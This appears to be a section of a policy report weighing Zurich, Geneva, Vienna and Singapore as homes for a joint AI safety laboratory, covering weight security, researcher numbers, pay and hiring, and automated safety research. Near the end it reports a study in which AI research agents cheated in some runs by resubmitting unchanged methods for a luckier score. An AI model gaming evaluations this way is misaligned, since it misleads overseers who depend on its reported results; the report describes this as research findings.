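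Remote access may become harder as security improves. Under the SL5 draft, the most sensitive models would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. A distant office could join that network only through encrypted links and if it met the same building and staff rules. A testing room in Vienna would need windowless walls and vetted staff even if the weights stayed in California. The task force is not yet sure that anyone can secure such a long link against the most capable states.

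American and Chinese researchers could work on part of this problem without sharing any weights. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests joint standards for protecting weights, including ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the model. An open research institute could do that work in any of the four cities.

For now, a testing laboratory could run most tests through remote queries and send a few people to the developer's building for tests that require the weights. But an American company would probably not admit the team's Chinese members, and the American government might refuse them visas. The most sensitive work would then take place on one power's territory without the other's scientists, and a neutral headquarters would make little difference to it.

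## How many AI researchers each city has

Security rules and national vetting would reduce the number of people a laboratory could hire, so the number of qualified researchers living near each site matters. Published figures differ greatly, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

### Ways of counting researchers

One way to count AI researchers is to look at who writes research papers. MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago, took papers from NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, and recorded where the authors worked. It found that 42 per cent of the leading researchers of 2022 worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. This method identifies people who do research, but it is poor at placing them in cities because authors at companies often give only their employer's name.

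Larger databases also have gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, covers only English-language publications and could not determine a country for 39 per cent of those from 2024.

A bigger problem is that companies keep more of their research secret, so counts of authors increasingly miss the people who train the best models. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, although their share of notable new models kept growing.

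Consultants and investors often count job profiles instead. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) defines AI talent as anyone with a degree and at least one listed skill. The skills include neural networks and reinforcement learning, but also data science and Apache Hadoop, a program for handling large datasets. By this definition, about 315,000 AI specialists moved to another country in 2025, more than all the AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI reports for the United States. Profile counts are also weak for China, where LinkedIn closed its service in 2023.

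Totals can differ widely even within a single study. *A Talented Home for AI*, an analysis from about 2023 by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, found 195,000 engineers in Europe with some AI experience but only about 43,000 dedicated AI practitioners.

A company's headcount in a city is a rough guide to how many AI researchers it has there. Google has around 5,000 staff in Zurich, but according to Greater Zurich Area's *Google in Greater Zurich*, they work on Search, YouTube and Google Cloud as well as on AI.

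### Three groups of very different size

People who work in AI are the largest group, and most published figures describe them. They include engineers who build customer-service chatbots or predict supermarket sales. Few people in the group could start work at a safety laboratory without further training.

Far fewer people can train or study frontier models. In late 2024, ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, cited an estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide knew how to build very large models, according to PCtipp's *ETH Zürich und EPFL vertiefen Zusammenarbeit für die KI in der Schweiz*. The universities had a reason to stress the shortage because they were announcing an institute that would train such specialists. The number has surely grown since. Studying a finished model also takes less experience than building one. A doctoral student who has never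 trained a large model can still examine the internals of an open one, so an open research institute could choose from many more people than the estimate suggests.

AI safety researchers are the smallest group. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that about 600 people worldwide worked on technical safety research and about 500 on policy and other safety work. The total depends on what counts as safety work, because a researcher who tricks models into revealing their training data may describe the work as computer security. None of the four candidate cities seems to have a safety team as large as the one at Britain's AI Security Institute in London, which has more than 100 technical staff.

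### National totals and figures per inhabitant

The best recent comparison, in a Stanford HAI report, covers countries rather than cities. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors by their visible output, such as papers, datasets and new models. The table also shows roughly how many of these people have a doctorate, calculated from the Stanford report's percentages, and how many of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 had an author in each country.

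| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 inhabitants | With a doctorate (approx.) | Papers in the top 100, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | 92,600 | 46 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | 17,600 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | 4,400 | 7 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 2,400 | 6 |
| Austria | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| China | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 41 |

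Switzerland and Singapore lead the world in AI authors and inventors per inhabitant. Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* says that Switzerland has twice as many AI researchers per inhabitant as the United States or Britain. That ratio is about right for Britain but closer to 1.7 for the United States.

Total numbers matter more for hiring, though. The United States has 22 times as many AI authors and inventors as Switzerland. Switzerland and Singapore together have fewer than half as many as Britain.

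The small countries do better on citations. Switzerland contributed to seven of the top 100 papers and Britain to nine, although Switzerland has less than a third as many authors and inventors. But these counts can change a lot from year to year. Australia's rose from two to 14 between 2023 and 2024.

Switzerland's AI researchers are spread over Zurich, Lausanne, Geneva, Basel and several smaller places, and one living in Basel could hardly commute to Geneva every day. Everyone in Singapore lives within about an hour of any site in the city. Zurich would need about two-thirds of the Swiss total to equal Singapore's, and it's unclear whether it has that many.

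The table covers only selected countries, so Austria's absence doesn't show that it has few researchers. The best figure for Vienna is an upper limit. Sequoia Capital found about 20,000 engineers with some AI expertise in London, more than twice as many as in any other European city. Vienna, Zurich and Geneva therefore each had fewer than about 10,000 at the time, even by this broad definition.

If only a tenth of the people in the American total lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, they would still outnumber the Swiss and Singaporean totals combined. The Bay Area's actual share is probably much higher.

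Beijing is harder to compare because Zeki leaves out China. In 2023 the city government claimed that Beijing had more than 40,000 people with core AI skills, about 60 per cent of the national total. It had an obvious reason to count generously, but the city is clearly strong in AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University, all in Beijing, are among the institutions with the most papers in the top 100.

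Neither Switzerland nor Singapore is gaining many AI researchers from abroad. According to Stanford HAI, barely more AI authors and inventors moved to Switzerland than left in 2025, while Singapore had a small net loss. Britain and the United States still had small net gains, although the American gain was less than a tenth of its 2022 peak.

### Zurich

Of the four cities, Zurich probably has the most people who can train frontier models, mainly because of Google. Blick's *400 Jobs* describes Google's Zurich office as the company's largest development site outside the United States, and Watson's *Die Schweiz wird zum KI-Standort* reports that Google develops part of its Gemini models there. Google doesn't seem to publish how many of its 5,000 employees in the city work on Gemini.

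Nvidia is reportedly the next largest of the AI employers with a known headcount. Blick reports that it has more than 300 people in Zurich and may soon have 400, though nobody has officially confirmed the figures. Its staff there write software for training humanoid robots in virtual worlds, which has little to do with testing language models.

The newer AI companies have much smaller offices. In 2025 Anthropic described its Zurich site as small and focused on research. By November 2026 about 20 people said on LinkedIn that they did AI development there, and roughly half had joined in the previous six months, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich*. Anthropic has reportedly rented space for about 150 desks in a former post office from 2027, but the letting agent has described the tenant only as an international technology company.

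Anthropic has a much larger presence in London than in Zurich. It had about 200 staff in London in May 2026 and planned an office there for 800, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026). The London staff include people in sales and support as well as researchers, so the gap in research is probably smaller. Still, the 20 people in Zurich are a tiny part of Anthropic's workforce, which Blick's *US-Tech-Gigant Anthropic krallt sich Zürcher Prestigebau* puts at 5,000 worldwide.

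OpenAI opened its Zurich office in December 2024 with three well-known researchers from Google DeepMind, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai (Heise, *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*). Meta hired all three about six months later. OpenAI does not appear to have published a current headcount for the office. An office that depends on three people can change quickly, so the number of famous companies in a city is a poor guide to how many AI researchers work there.

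ETH Zurich is the more dependable source of researchers for an international laboratory. The Swiss National AI Institute, which it founded with EPFL, can draw on more than 70 AI professorships across Switzerland, according to PCtipp. In September 2025 the two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Apertus is much less capable than the leading models, but its developers have trained a large model from scratch and, unlike Google's staff, can tell a laboratory everything about how they did it.

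The Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme, trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, about two hours from Zurich by train. The initiative started with 10 million hours of computing on Alps's chips, enough to occupy the whole machine for about six weeks.

Several groups in Zurich do safety research or closely related work. At ETH, Florian Tramèr's laboratory studies attacks on AI models, including ways to extract their training data. Martin Vechev's group works on proving and testing the reliability of AI systems, and helped turn the EU AI Act's requirements into tests for language models. Lakera, a company founded in Zurich, protects AI applications against manipulation. A student group, Zurich AI Safety, introduces newcomers to the field. Together they could supply perhaps a few dozen suitable people, many of them doctoral students who will soon leave for other jobs.

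Greater Zurich Area, the agency that markets the region to companies, acknowledges in its article *Building Tech World's Secret R&D Hub* that Zurich's talent pool is small by global standards and that teams grow more slowly there than in London, Paris or Amsterdam. The agency has an incentive to claim the opposite, so this is more convincing than its praise for the city.

More researchers may be willing to come to Zurich. ETH's president, Joël Mesot, said in a January 2026 interview with SRF, *Joël Mesot am WEF*, that twice as many professors were applying as before, which he linked to political pressure on American universities. But he was speaking of all subjects, not just AI, and most applicants do not get a post.

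### Geneva and Lausanne

Geneva has many scientists, but few of them work on frontier AI. CERN employs roughly 2,700 people, and thousands of visiting physicists use its machines. Some have considerable experience with machine learning, which CERN's experiments use to decide within microseconds which particle collisions to record. They would need time to learn to study language models, but could learn faster than most people. CERN's engineers also know how to run large computing systems.

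The University of Geneva also has machine learning researchers, but far fewer than ETH. Geneva is stronger in policy. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, for example, advises diplomats there on governing advanced AI. The institute's staff would suit an assessment body better than either of the other kinds of laboratory.

The nearest large group of AI researchers to Geneva is at EPFL in Lausanne, about 60 kilometres away. The train to Lausanne takes around 40 minutes, and the full journey to the campus takes about an hour, which many people would accept two or three days a week but perhaps not every day. Zurich is more than two hours from Lausanne, so EPFL's researchers are part of Geneva's talent pool rather than Zurich's.

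EPFL, in Lausanne, also does some research directly relevant to AI safety. Robert West's group studied Meta's Llama 2 models and found that their internal processing seemed to pass through something close to English even when the prompt and the answer were in other languages. Nicolas Flammarion's group has shown that fairly simple prompts can defeat the safeguards of leading models. A site between Geneva and Lausanne, such as Nyon, could draw on both CERN and EPFL while staying close to Geneva's diplomats.

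CERN has large data centres near Geneva, but they mostly process its own experimental data. A laboratory in Geneva would more likely use the Alps supercomputer remotely, as researchers at EPFL do.

### Vienna

Vienna has good computer scientists, but none of the leading American or Chinese AI companies seems to have a major research laboratory there. Austria's best-known AI researcher, Sepp Hochreiter, who helped invent an important earlier type of neural network for handling language, works in Linz, more than an hour away by train.

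Vienna's most relevant research institute is the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) in Klosterneuburg, just outside the city. It covers the natural sciences, mathematics and computer science, so only a small part of its staff works on AI. Dan Alistarh's group there helped develop GPTQ, a widely used method that stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model can run on fewer chips. An open research institute with a limited computing budget would benefit from such skills.

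TU Wien, the city's technical university, and ISTA are both strong in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program does what it should. Thomas Henzinger's group at ISTA has also worked on programs that monitor an AI system while it runs and raise an alarm if it encounters unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a frontier model, so this expertise would help a laboratory more with the software around a model than with the model itself. It would also suit research on verifying that states comply with international agreements, which Vienna's inspectors and diplomats have experience with.

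Vienna probably has a fair number of people who could study open models, but very few who have trained frontier models. It has a small AI safety community, and the University of Vienna and ISTA could train more researchers over time. The nearest public supercomputer is MUSICA, which has machines in Vienna, Linz and Innsbruck.

### Singapore

Singapore's strength is its universities, and it no longer has to send its best students abroad. Ang reports that the National University of Singapore ranked eighth and Nanyang Technological University twelfth in this year's QS world university rankings. These rankings cover all subjects, so the citation figures are better evidence for AI.

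*OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms that have set up AI*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, describes a five-year, S$1 billion government plan for AI research in public institutions. It also reports more than 70 company "centres of excellence" in AI. That number is little use for estimating how many people could study a frontier model, since one of the centres belongs to KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm.

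AI Singapore, a national programme, develops the SEA-LION language models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first versions itself and has since adapted models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Its engineers therefore have experience with both American and Chinese open models, which is close to what an open research institute would need.

The Singapore government's AI safety institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its staff already test AI models with foreign partners, which no public body in the other three cities does. The institute appears to be much smaller than its British counterpart.

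OpenAI's laboratory in Singapore is less useful to a safety laboratory than its name suggests. Ang writes that it will be a hub for "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' organizations to adapt the company's products. Anthropic was advertising for people in finance, product support and economic research. Such jobs bring in few people who know how to train a frontier model.

Google DeepMind is the main exception. Its Singapore team includes researchers led by Yi Tay who work on reasoning in the Gemini models. Google's research group in Singapore is much newer than the one in Zurich. Meta's Superintelligence Labs also have a presence in the city, according to Milli Chronicle. Neither company seems to publish a local headcount.

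### Whether American employers make Zurich less neutral

Nearly all the large AI companies in Zurich are American, so the Chinese government could reasonably ask how neutral the city's researchers are. A Google employee owes the company confidentiality and has to follow American export controls when working with its technology. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would also have applied to a Swiss or German researcher at the company's Zurich office.

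Technology companies also have influence in the universities. Marc Pollefeys, for example, is a professor at ETH and the director of a Microsoft laboratory. Google engineers teach at ETH, and Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* reports that Google gave the university's AI centre half a million francs this year. ETH's governing council assigned far more, 20 million francs of public money, to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028, so it is hard to argue that Google controls the research.

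Career prospects probably matter more than gifts. According to a count cited by Blick, seven of the 12 former ETH AI Center doctoral students whose later careers are public went to American technology companies. That sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) similarly reports that American companies recruit many ETH and EPFL graduates, and that many do not stay in Switzerland. Greater Zurich's marketing agency says talent rarely leaves the region. Both could be partly right, since a graduate who joins Google's Zurich office stays in the city.

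A Chinese official might worry that a young Swiss researcher at the laboratory hopes to work for Google next and would take knowledge of Chinese models along. The same researcher might hesitate to publish a damaging test of a future employer's product. The laboratory could reduce these ordinary conflicts of interest by requiring staff to wait before joining a developer whose models they had tested, but this would make its jobs less attractive.

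But working for an American company does not make someone an agent of the American government. Google's staff in Zurich include people of 85 nationalities. The problem is also smaller for an open research institute than for a testing laboratory, where Beijing would have to trust former employees of American companies with unreleased Chinese models.

Swissinfo quotes Pollefeys as saying that Switzerland's neutrality helps it attract specialists from the EU, the United States and the Middle East. He did not mention China, perhaps partly because ETH screens Chinese applicants. That screening suggests that Zurich would have to work harder to attract Chinese researchers than American ones.

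### Cities with companies from both sides

Zurich, like Singapore, has both American and Chinese companies. Huawei has a research centre near the city, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Greater Zurich's AI Surge*, and Watson reported in early 2025 that TikTok had also opened an office in Zurich. But Huawei's centre is one Chinese laboratory among many American ones, and published figures for its staff are hard to find.

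The Chinese presence in Singapore is broader. Tencent and Alibaba use the city to expand abroad, Manus moved its headquarters there, and ByteDance has AI researchers there. Ang reports that Chinese technology companies offer people with AI doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year to work in Singapore, so they are evidently hiring researchers as well as salespeople. Milli Chronicle mentions a new AI video company founded by former Alibaba executives.

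Singapore therefore seems to be the only one of the four cities where American and Chinese companies both employ a substantial number of AI workers. The numbers of American and Chinese citizens working there may not be equal, though. An executive quoted by Ang says limits on travel from China lead some companies to hire local staff, so a member of ByteDance's team might well be Singaporean or Malaysian.

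Their experience would still be useful. A laboratory in Singapore could hire one engineer who had worked with a Chinese company's models and another who had worked with Google's, without asking either to move. In Zurich, it could easily find an engineer who had worked with Google's models but would probably have to look abroad for one who had worked with a Chinese company's.

Unlike Singapore's companies, institutions in Geneva and Vienna already have both American and Chinese scientists. Physicists from American and Chinese institutes work together on CERN's experiments, and both nationalities are well represented at IIASA outside Vienna. These scientists have experience working with colleagues from a rival country, but very few of them know how to test a frontier model.

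## What a small local pool costs a safety laboratory

In any of the four cities, the laboratory would have to bring in most of its researchers from elsewhere. The cost depends on how large the laboratory is, how long people stay and, increasingly, how much of the work AI systems can do.

### How London built its institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does much of the work a joint laboratory would do. In June 2023 the ministry that now runs it had one AI researcher. Eleven months later it had more than 30, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). AISI's *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. At that average pace of about 33 people a year, a joint laboratory would take six years to hire 200 researchers. If its costs grew in proportion, it would need about £130 million a year, many times what IIASA receives from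 its members.

Even with Google DeepMind in the same city, AISI looked abroad for staff. In 2024 it planned to open an office in San Francisco, with a technical team under its own research director, to recruit from the Bay Area (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*). Its current careers page lists desks in London and six other British cities but does not mention San Francisco.

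AISI also needed exceptions to the government's hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI's candidates expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI appoint a limited number of people without open competition, provided it interviewed them thoroughly. An intergovernmental laboratory could write similar rules for itself, but few people could move a family from California or Beijing to Vienna in a week.

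A large national pool does not guarantee a large institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, although far more AI researchers live in the United States than in Britain. Money and flexible hiring rules probably explain much of AISI's growth.

Public research bodies in other fields have recruited mostly from abroad. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, which the Japanese government founded on an island far from Tokyo, recruits more than half its professors from outside Japan and gives them several years of guaranteed research money. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory attracts scientists from many countries to Heidelberg, a German city of about 160,000 people. These examples show that good scientists will move to a small place, but that may not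 be true of frontier AI researchers, because neither institution has to compete with companies that offer millions of dollars a year.

### A laboratory of 200 researchers

Nobody publishes the number of qualified people in each city, so an estimate has to rely on assumptions. This one starts with *D*, the number of AI authors and inventors with a doctorate in the country, and multiplies it by three fractions:

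local hires = *D* × *s* × *q* × *h*

Stanford HAI's data give a *D* of about 4,400 for Switzerland, 2,400 for Singapore and 17,600 for Britain. A fraction *s* of these people live within commuting distance. The example assumes that Zurich has half of the Swiss total, Geneva and Lausanne together have a quarter, Singapore has all of its own total, and London has half of the British total. The data have no figure for Austria, so the 800 people assumed for Vienna are a guess.

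The fraction *q*, here one in five, is the share who know enough about language models to start quickly. The last fraction, *h*, is the share of those people the laboratory could hire. It is one in ten in the main case, because most of them have jobs they want to keep and some would fail the security checks. For Zurich, this gives 4,400 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 44 local hires.

| City | Qualified people | Share needed to fill all 200 posts | Brought in if *h* = 5% | Brought in if *h* = 10% | Brought in if *h* = 20% |
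|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 440 | 45% | 178 | 156 | 112 |
| Geneva | 220 | 91% | 189 | 178 | 156 |
| Vienna | 160 | 125% | 192 | 184 | 168 |
| Singapore | 480 | 42% | 176 | 152 | 104 |
| London | 1,760 | 11% | 112 | 24 | 0 |

The four candidates differ much less from each other than from London. In the main case, Vienna would have to bring in 32 more people than Singapore, but 160 more than London. The gap between Zurich and Singapore is too small to rank them, since a slightly different guess about where Swiss researchers live would reverse it. Zurich's *q* is probably higher than one in five because of Google's work on Gemini, but its *h* may be lower because Google pays so well.

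A joint laboratory could not fill all its posts locally even in London. Suppose the United States and China each wanted a third of the 200 posts for their own citizens, as each superpower paid a third of IIASA's budget. That would leave 66 posts for everyone else. If we ignore the Americans and Chinese who already live in each city, the laboratory would have to bring in 134 people in London. The smaller local pools would raise that number by 22 in Zurich and by 50 in Vienna. Nobody has proposed such quotas, but both governments would probably insist on a substantial number of their own people.

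### Pay and the time it takes to hire

The AI Security Institute pays much less than AI companies do. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The base salary stops at about £75,000, and a special technical allowance makes up the rest. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty".

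Some people evidently accept much lower pay for work they consider important. A version of the same article in The Indian Express describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a red team at AISI and chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. His team tests the newest models and reports flaws to the companies, which then try to fix them. A testing laboratory with good access to models could offer similar work, but an open research institute would need to attract people some other way.

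No study seems to have measured how much extra pay AI researchers would want for moving to Vienna or Geneva instead of London. The closest evidence is an old case in which IIASA needed salary supplements to attract Americans to Laxenburg, near Vienna. Recruiting might be easier in Singapore, because AISI's top salary of about $195,000 falls within the range that Chinese companies there offer people with AI doctorates.

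Slow hiring would hurt a testing laboratory more than the other kinds because companies release models on their own schedules. Security checks could add to the delay. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but common British clearances usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, according to its *Careers* page. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that clearance rules can keep foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*).

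### Partners and replacements

A researcher may turn down a good job because their partner cannot find one nearby. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found in *Power Couples* (2000) that American couples in which both partners had degrees were increasingly concentrated in large metropolitan areas. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of finding two suitable jobs in a small place. Janice Compton and Robert Pollak later argued that such couples mostly form in large cities rather than move there, which leaves the effect on a laboratory's recruitment uncertain.

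Work-permit rules and language would also affect partners' chances of finding work. Switzerland and Austria make it easier for the families of international officials to get work permits. Since 2021, Singapore has required most partners on a dependant's pass to get their own work pass, although the laboratory's host agreement could change that for the partners of its staff. English is enough for many jobs in Singapore, whereas a partner in Vienna or Zurich would often need German. There are no good figures on how often AI researchers refuse a job because their partner would struggle to find work.

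The laboratory would have to keep recruiting after it had filled its 200 posts. If people stayed four years on average, 50 would leave each year. In the main case, without national quotas, Zurich would need 39 newcomers every year, Vienna 46 and London six. Someone who left the London institute could take a job at Google DeepMind and still be available for advice, whereas most people who left a laboratory in Vienna would probably leave the city too.

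The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that several AISI employees took sick leave because of stress and that the pace of testing had lowered morale. The institute has also lost senior people. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. AISI does not seem to publish how long its staff stay, so the four-year average is an assumption.

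### Contact with frontier developers

Researchers in a large cluster of companies hear about failed experiments and new methods before anyone publishes them. Enrico Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, estimated that inventors in computing, semiconductors and biology produced roughly 0.07 per cent more patents a year for each 1 per cent increase in the size of their local cluster. By that estimate, a researcher in a cluster one-tenth the size would produce about 15 per cent fewer patents.

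That loss would be noticeable, but it would not justify giving up a site that both powers accept. The estimate is also rough, because Moretti's data end years before the first large language models and patents are a poor measure of safety research.

Informal contact has limits even in London. The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a formal partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and closer cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory in Geneva could sign similar agreements if the companies were willing. Casual conversations with developers would also be partly a security problem for a testing laboratory.

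### Secondments, fixed terms and tax-free pay

Companies and national institutes could lend staff to the laboratory and keep paying them, which would largely remove the pay gap. In 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to make such secondments possible between their institutes, though neither seems to have published how many people have moved. Most national institutes are too small to spare many people. Ten institutes sending two people each would fill a tenth of the laboratory's posts.

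Companies could second more staff, but an OpenAI employee could hardly test an unreleased model from Anthropic or a Chinese competitor. Company secondments would therefore suit an open research institute better than a testing laboratory. China would also have to decide whether to trust American secondees who expected to return to their old employers.

Fixed terms make recruiting easier, because a researcher might spend two years in Vienna without selling a house in California. The molecular biology laboratory in Heidelberg limits most contracts to nine years, so that its scientists take what they have learned back to other institutes. But two-year terms would raise the number of replacements in the example from 50 to 100 a year. New testers also need months to learn the laboratory's methods, so with very short terms it might never have enough experienced people.

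An intergovernmental laboratory has the advantage of tax-free pay. AISI's top salary of £145,000 in London leaves about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, ignoring pension contributions. Switzerland and Austria normally exempt the salaries of intergovernmental organizations based there, so a laboratory in Geneva, Zurich or Vienna could match that take-home pay by paying £89,000. The exemption would be worth less in Singapore, where the top rate of income tax is 24 per cent.

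American staff would benefit less because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, although they can exclude roughly the first $130,000 of foreign earnings. The laboratory could reimburse the tax they owed above that, as the UN does for its American staff. Even with these tax benefits, the laboratory's pay would not match the best company offers. A researcher who earned $2 million a year in California would keep about half after tax, which is five times AISI's top pre-tax salary.

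Putting the council in Geneva and the researchers in Zurich would raise the number of local hires in the example from 22 to 44. A second research site near Lausanne would bring the total to 66, exactly the number of posts left once the American and Chinese thirds are filled. But the two research teams could not easily work together in person, and a testing laboratory would have to guard two buildings. Vienna and Singapore have no similar partner nearby in the same country, although Vienna could recruit some people from Linz.

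### Whether AI systems can do part of the research

A small local hiring pool would matter less if AI systems could do much of the work. The strongest evidence that they could comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten common problems in AI models, such as deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again.

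The agents improved a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 would have closed half the gap. The study combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general tasks.

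The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents on one problem for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips.

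Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Someone had to choose and check the benchmarks first, and methods the agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalize.

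In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task with no score to improve. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall.

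The agents began with sensible ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as discoveries. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults.

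Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between their results probably comes from the tasks rather than the model. The agents did well when people had already defined success and poorly when the agents had to define it themselves.

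### How automation changes the need for staff

Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* makes a similar distinction between kinds of safety work. Where developers agree on a threat and have built defences against it, as they have for biological misuse, testers can concentrate on breaking those defences. Loss of control over AI systems is harder to study because people disagree about whether and how it could happen. AI agents could soon do much of the first kind of work, but the second still needs researchers who can choose useful questions and tell when an answer is bad.

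AISI's advert distinguishes research scientists, who choose questions and are responsible for the conclusions, from research engineers, who build the systems for the experiments. If half of the laboratory's 200 posts were for engineers and agents could do three-quarters of the engineers' work, the laboratory would need 125 people. With the same number of local hires as before, Zurich would have to bring in 81 people instead of 156, and Vienna 109 instead of 184.

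That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining posts would go mostly to experienced scientists, who are the hardest to find locally. People would also have to check the agents' work. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents produced far more methods for each problem than a researcher could easily repeat by hand, so the agents had to write a short paper about each one. The laboratory might also use cheaper experiments to study more problems rather than employ fewer people.

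The amount of work may also grow. AISI recently warned that AI companies, by using AI to build their next models, had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If companies release stronger models more often, testers will have more to examine. Newer agents may also overcome some of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found, and the team plans to repeat its experiments with models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

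Work like Chen and colleagues' needs about 150 training runs of half an hour each, or 75 hours on one chip, which an institute in any of the four cities could rent. Access to the agents is a greater difficulty. If Washington withdrew an American model, a researcher who had moved to Zurich could keep working but would lose any agent built on that model.

China would also have to trust the agents. In the main experiments, a Claude model did the research and another instance of the same model checked the code for cheating. Beijing might not accept safety findings that an American company's product had both produced and checked. An open research institute could run a second group of agents on a Chinese open model and compare the results, but neither study tested whether a Chinese model could do this work.
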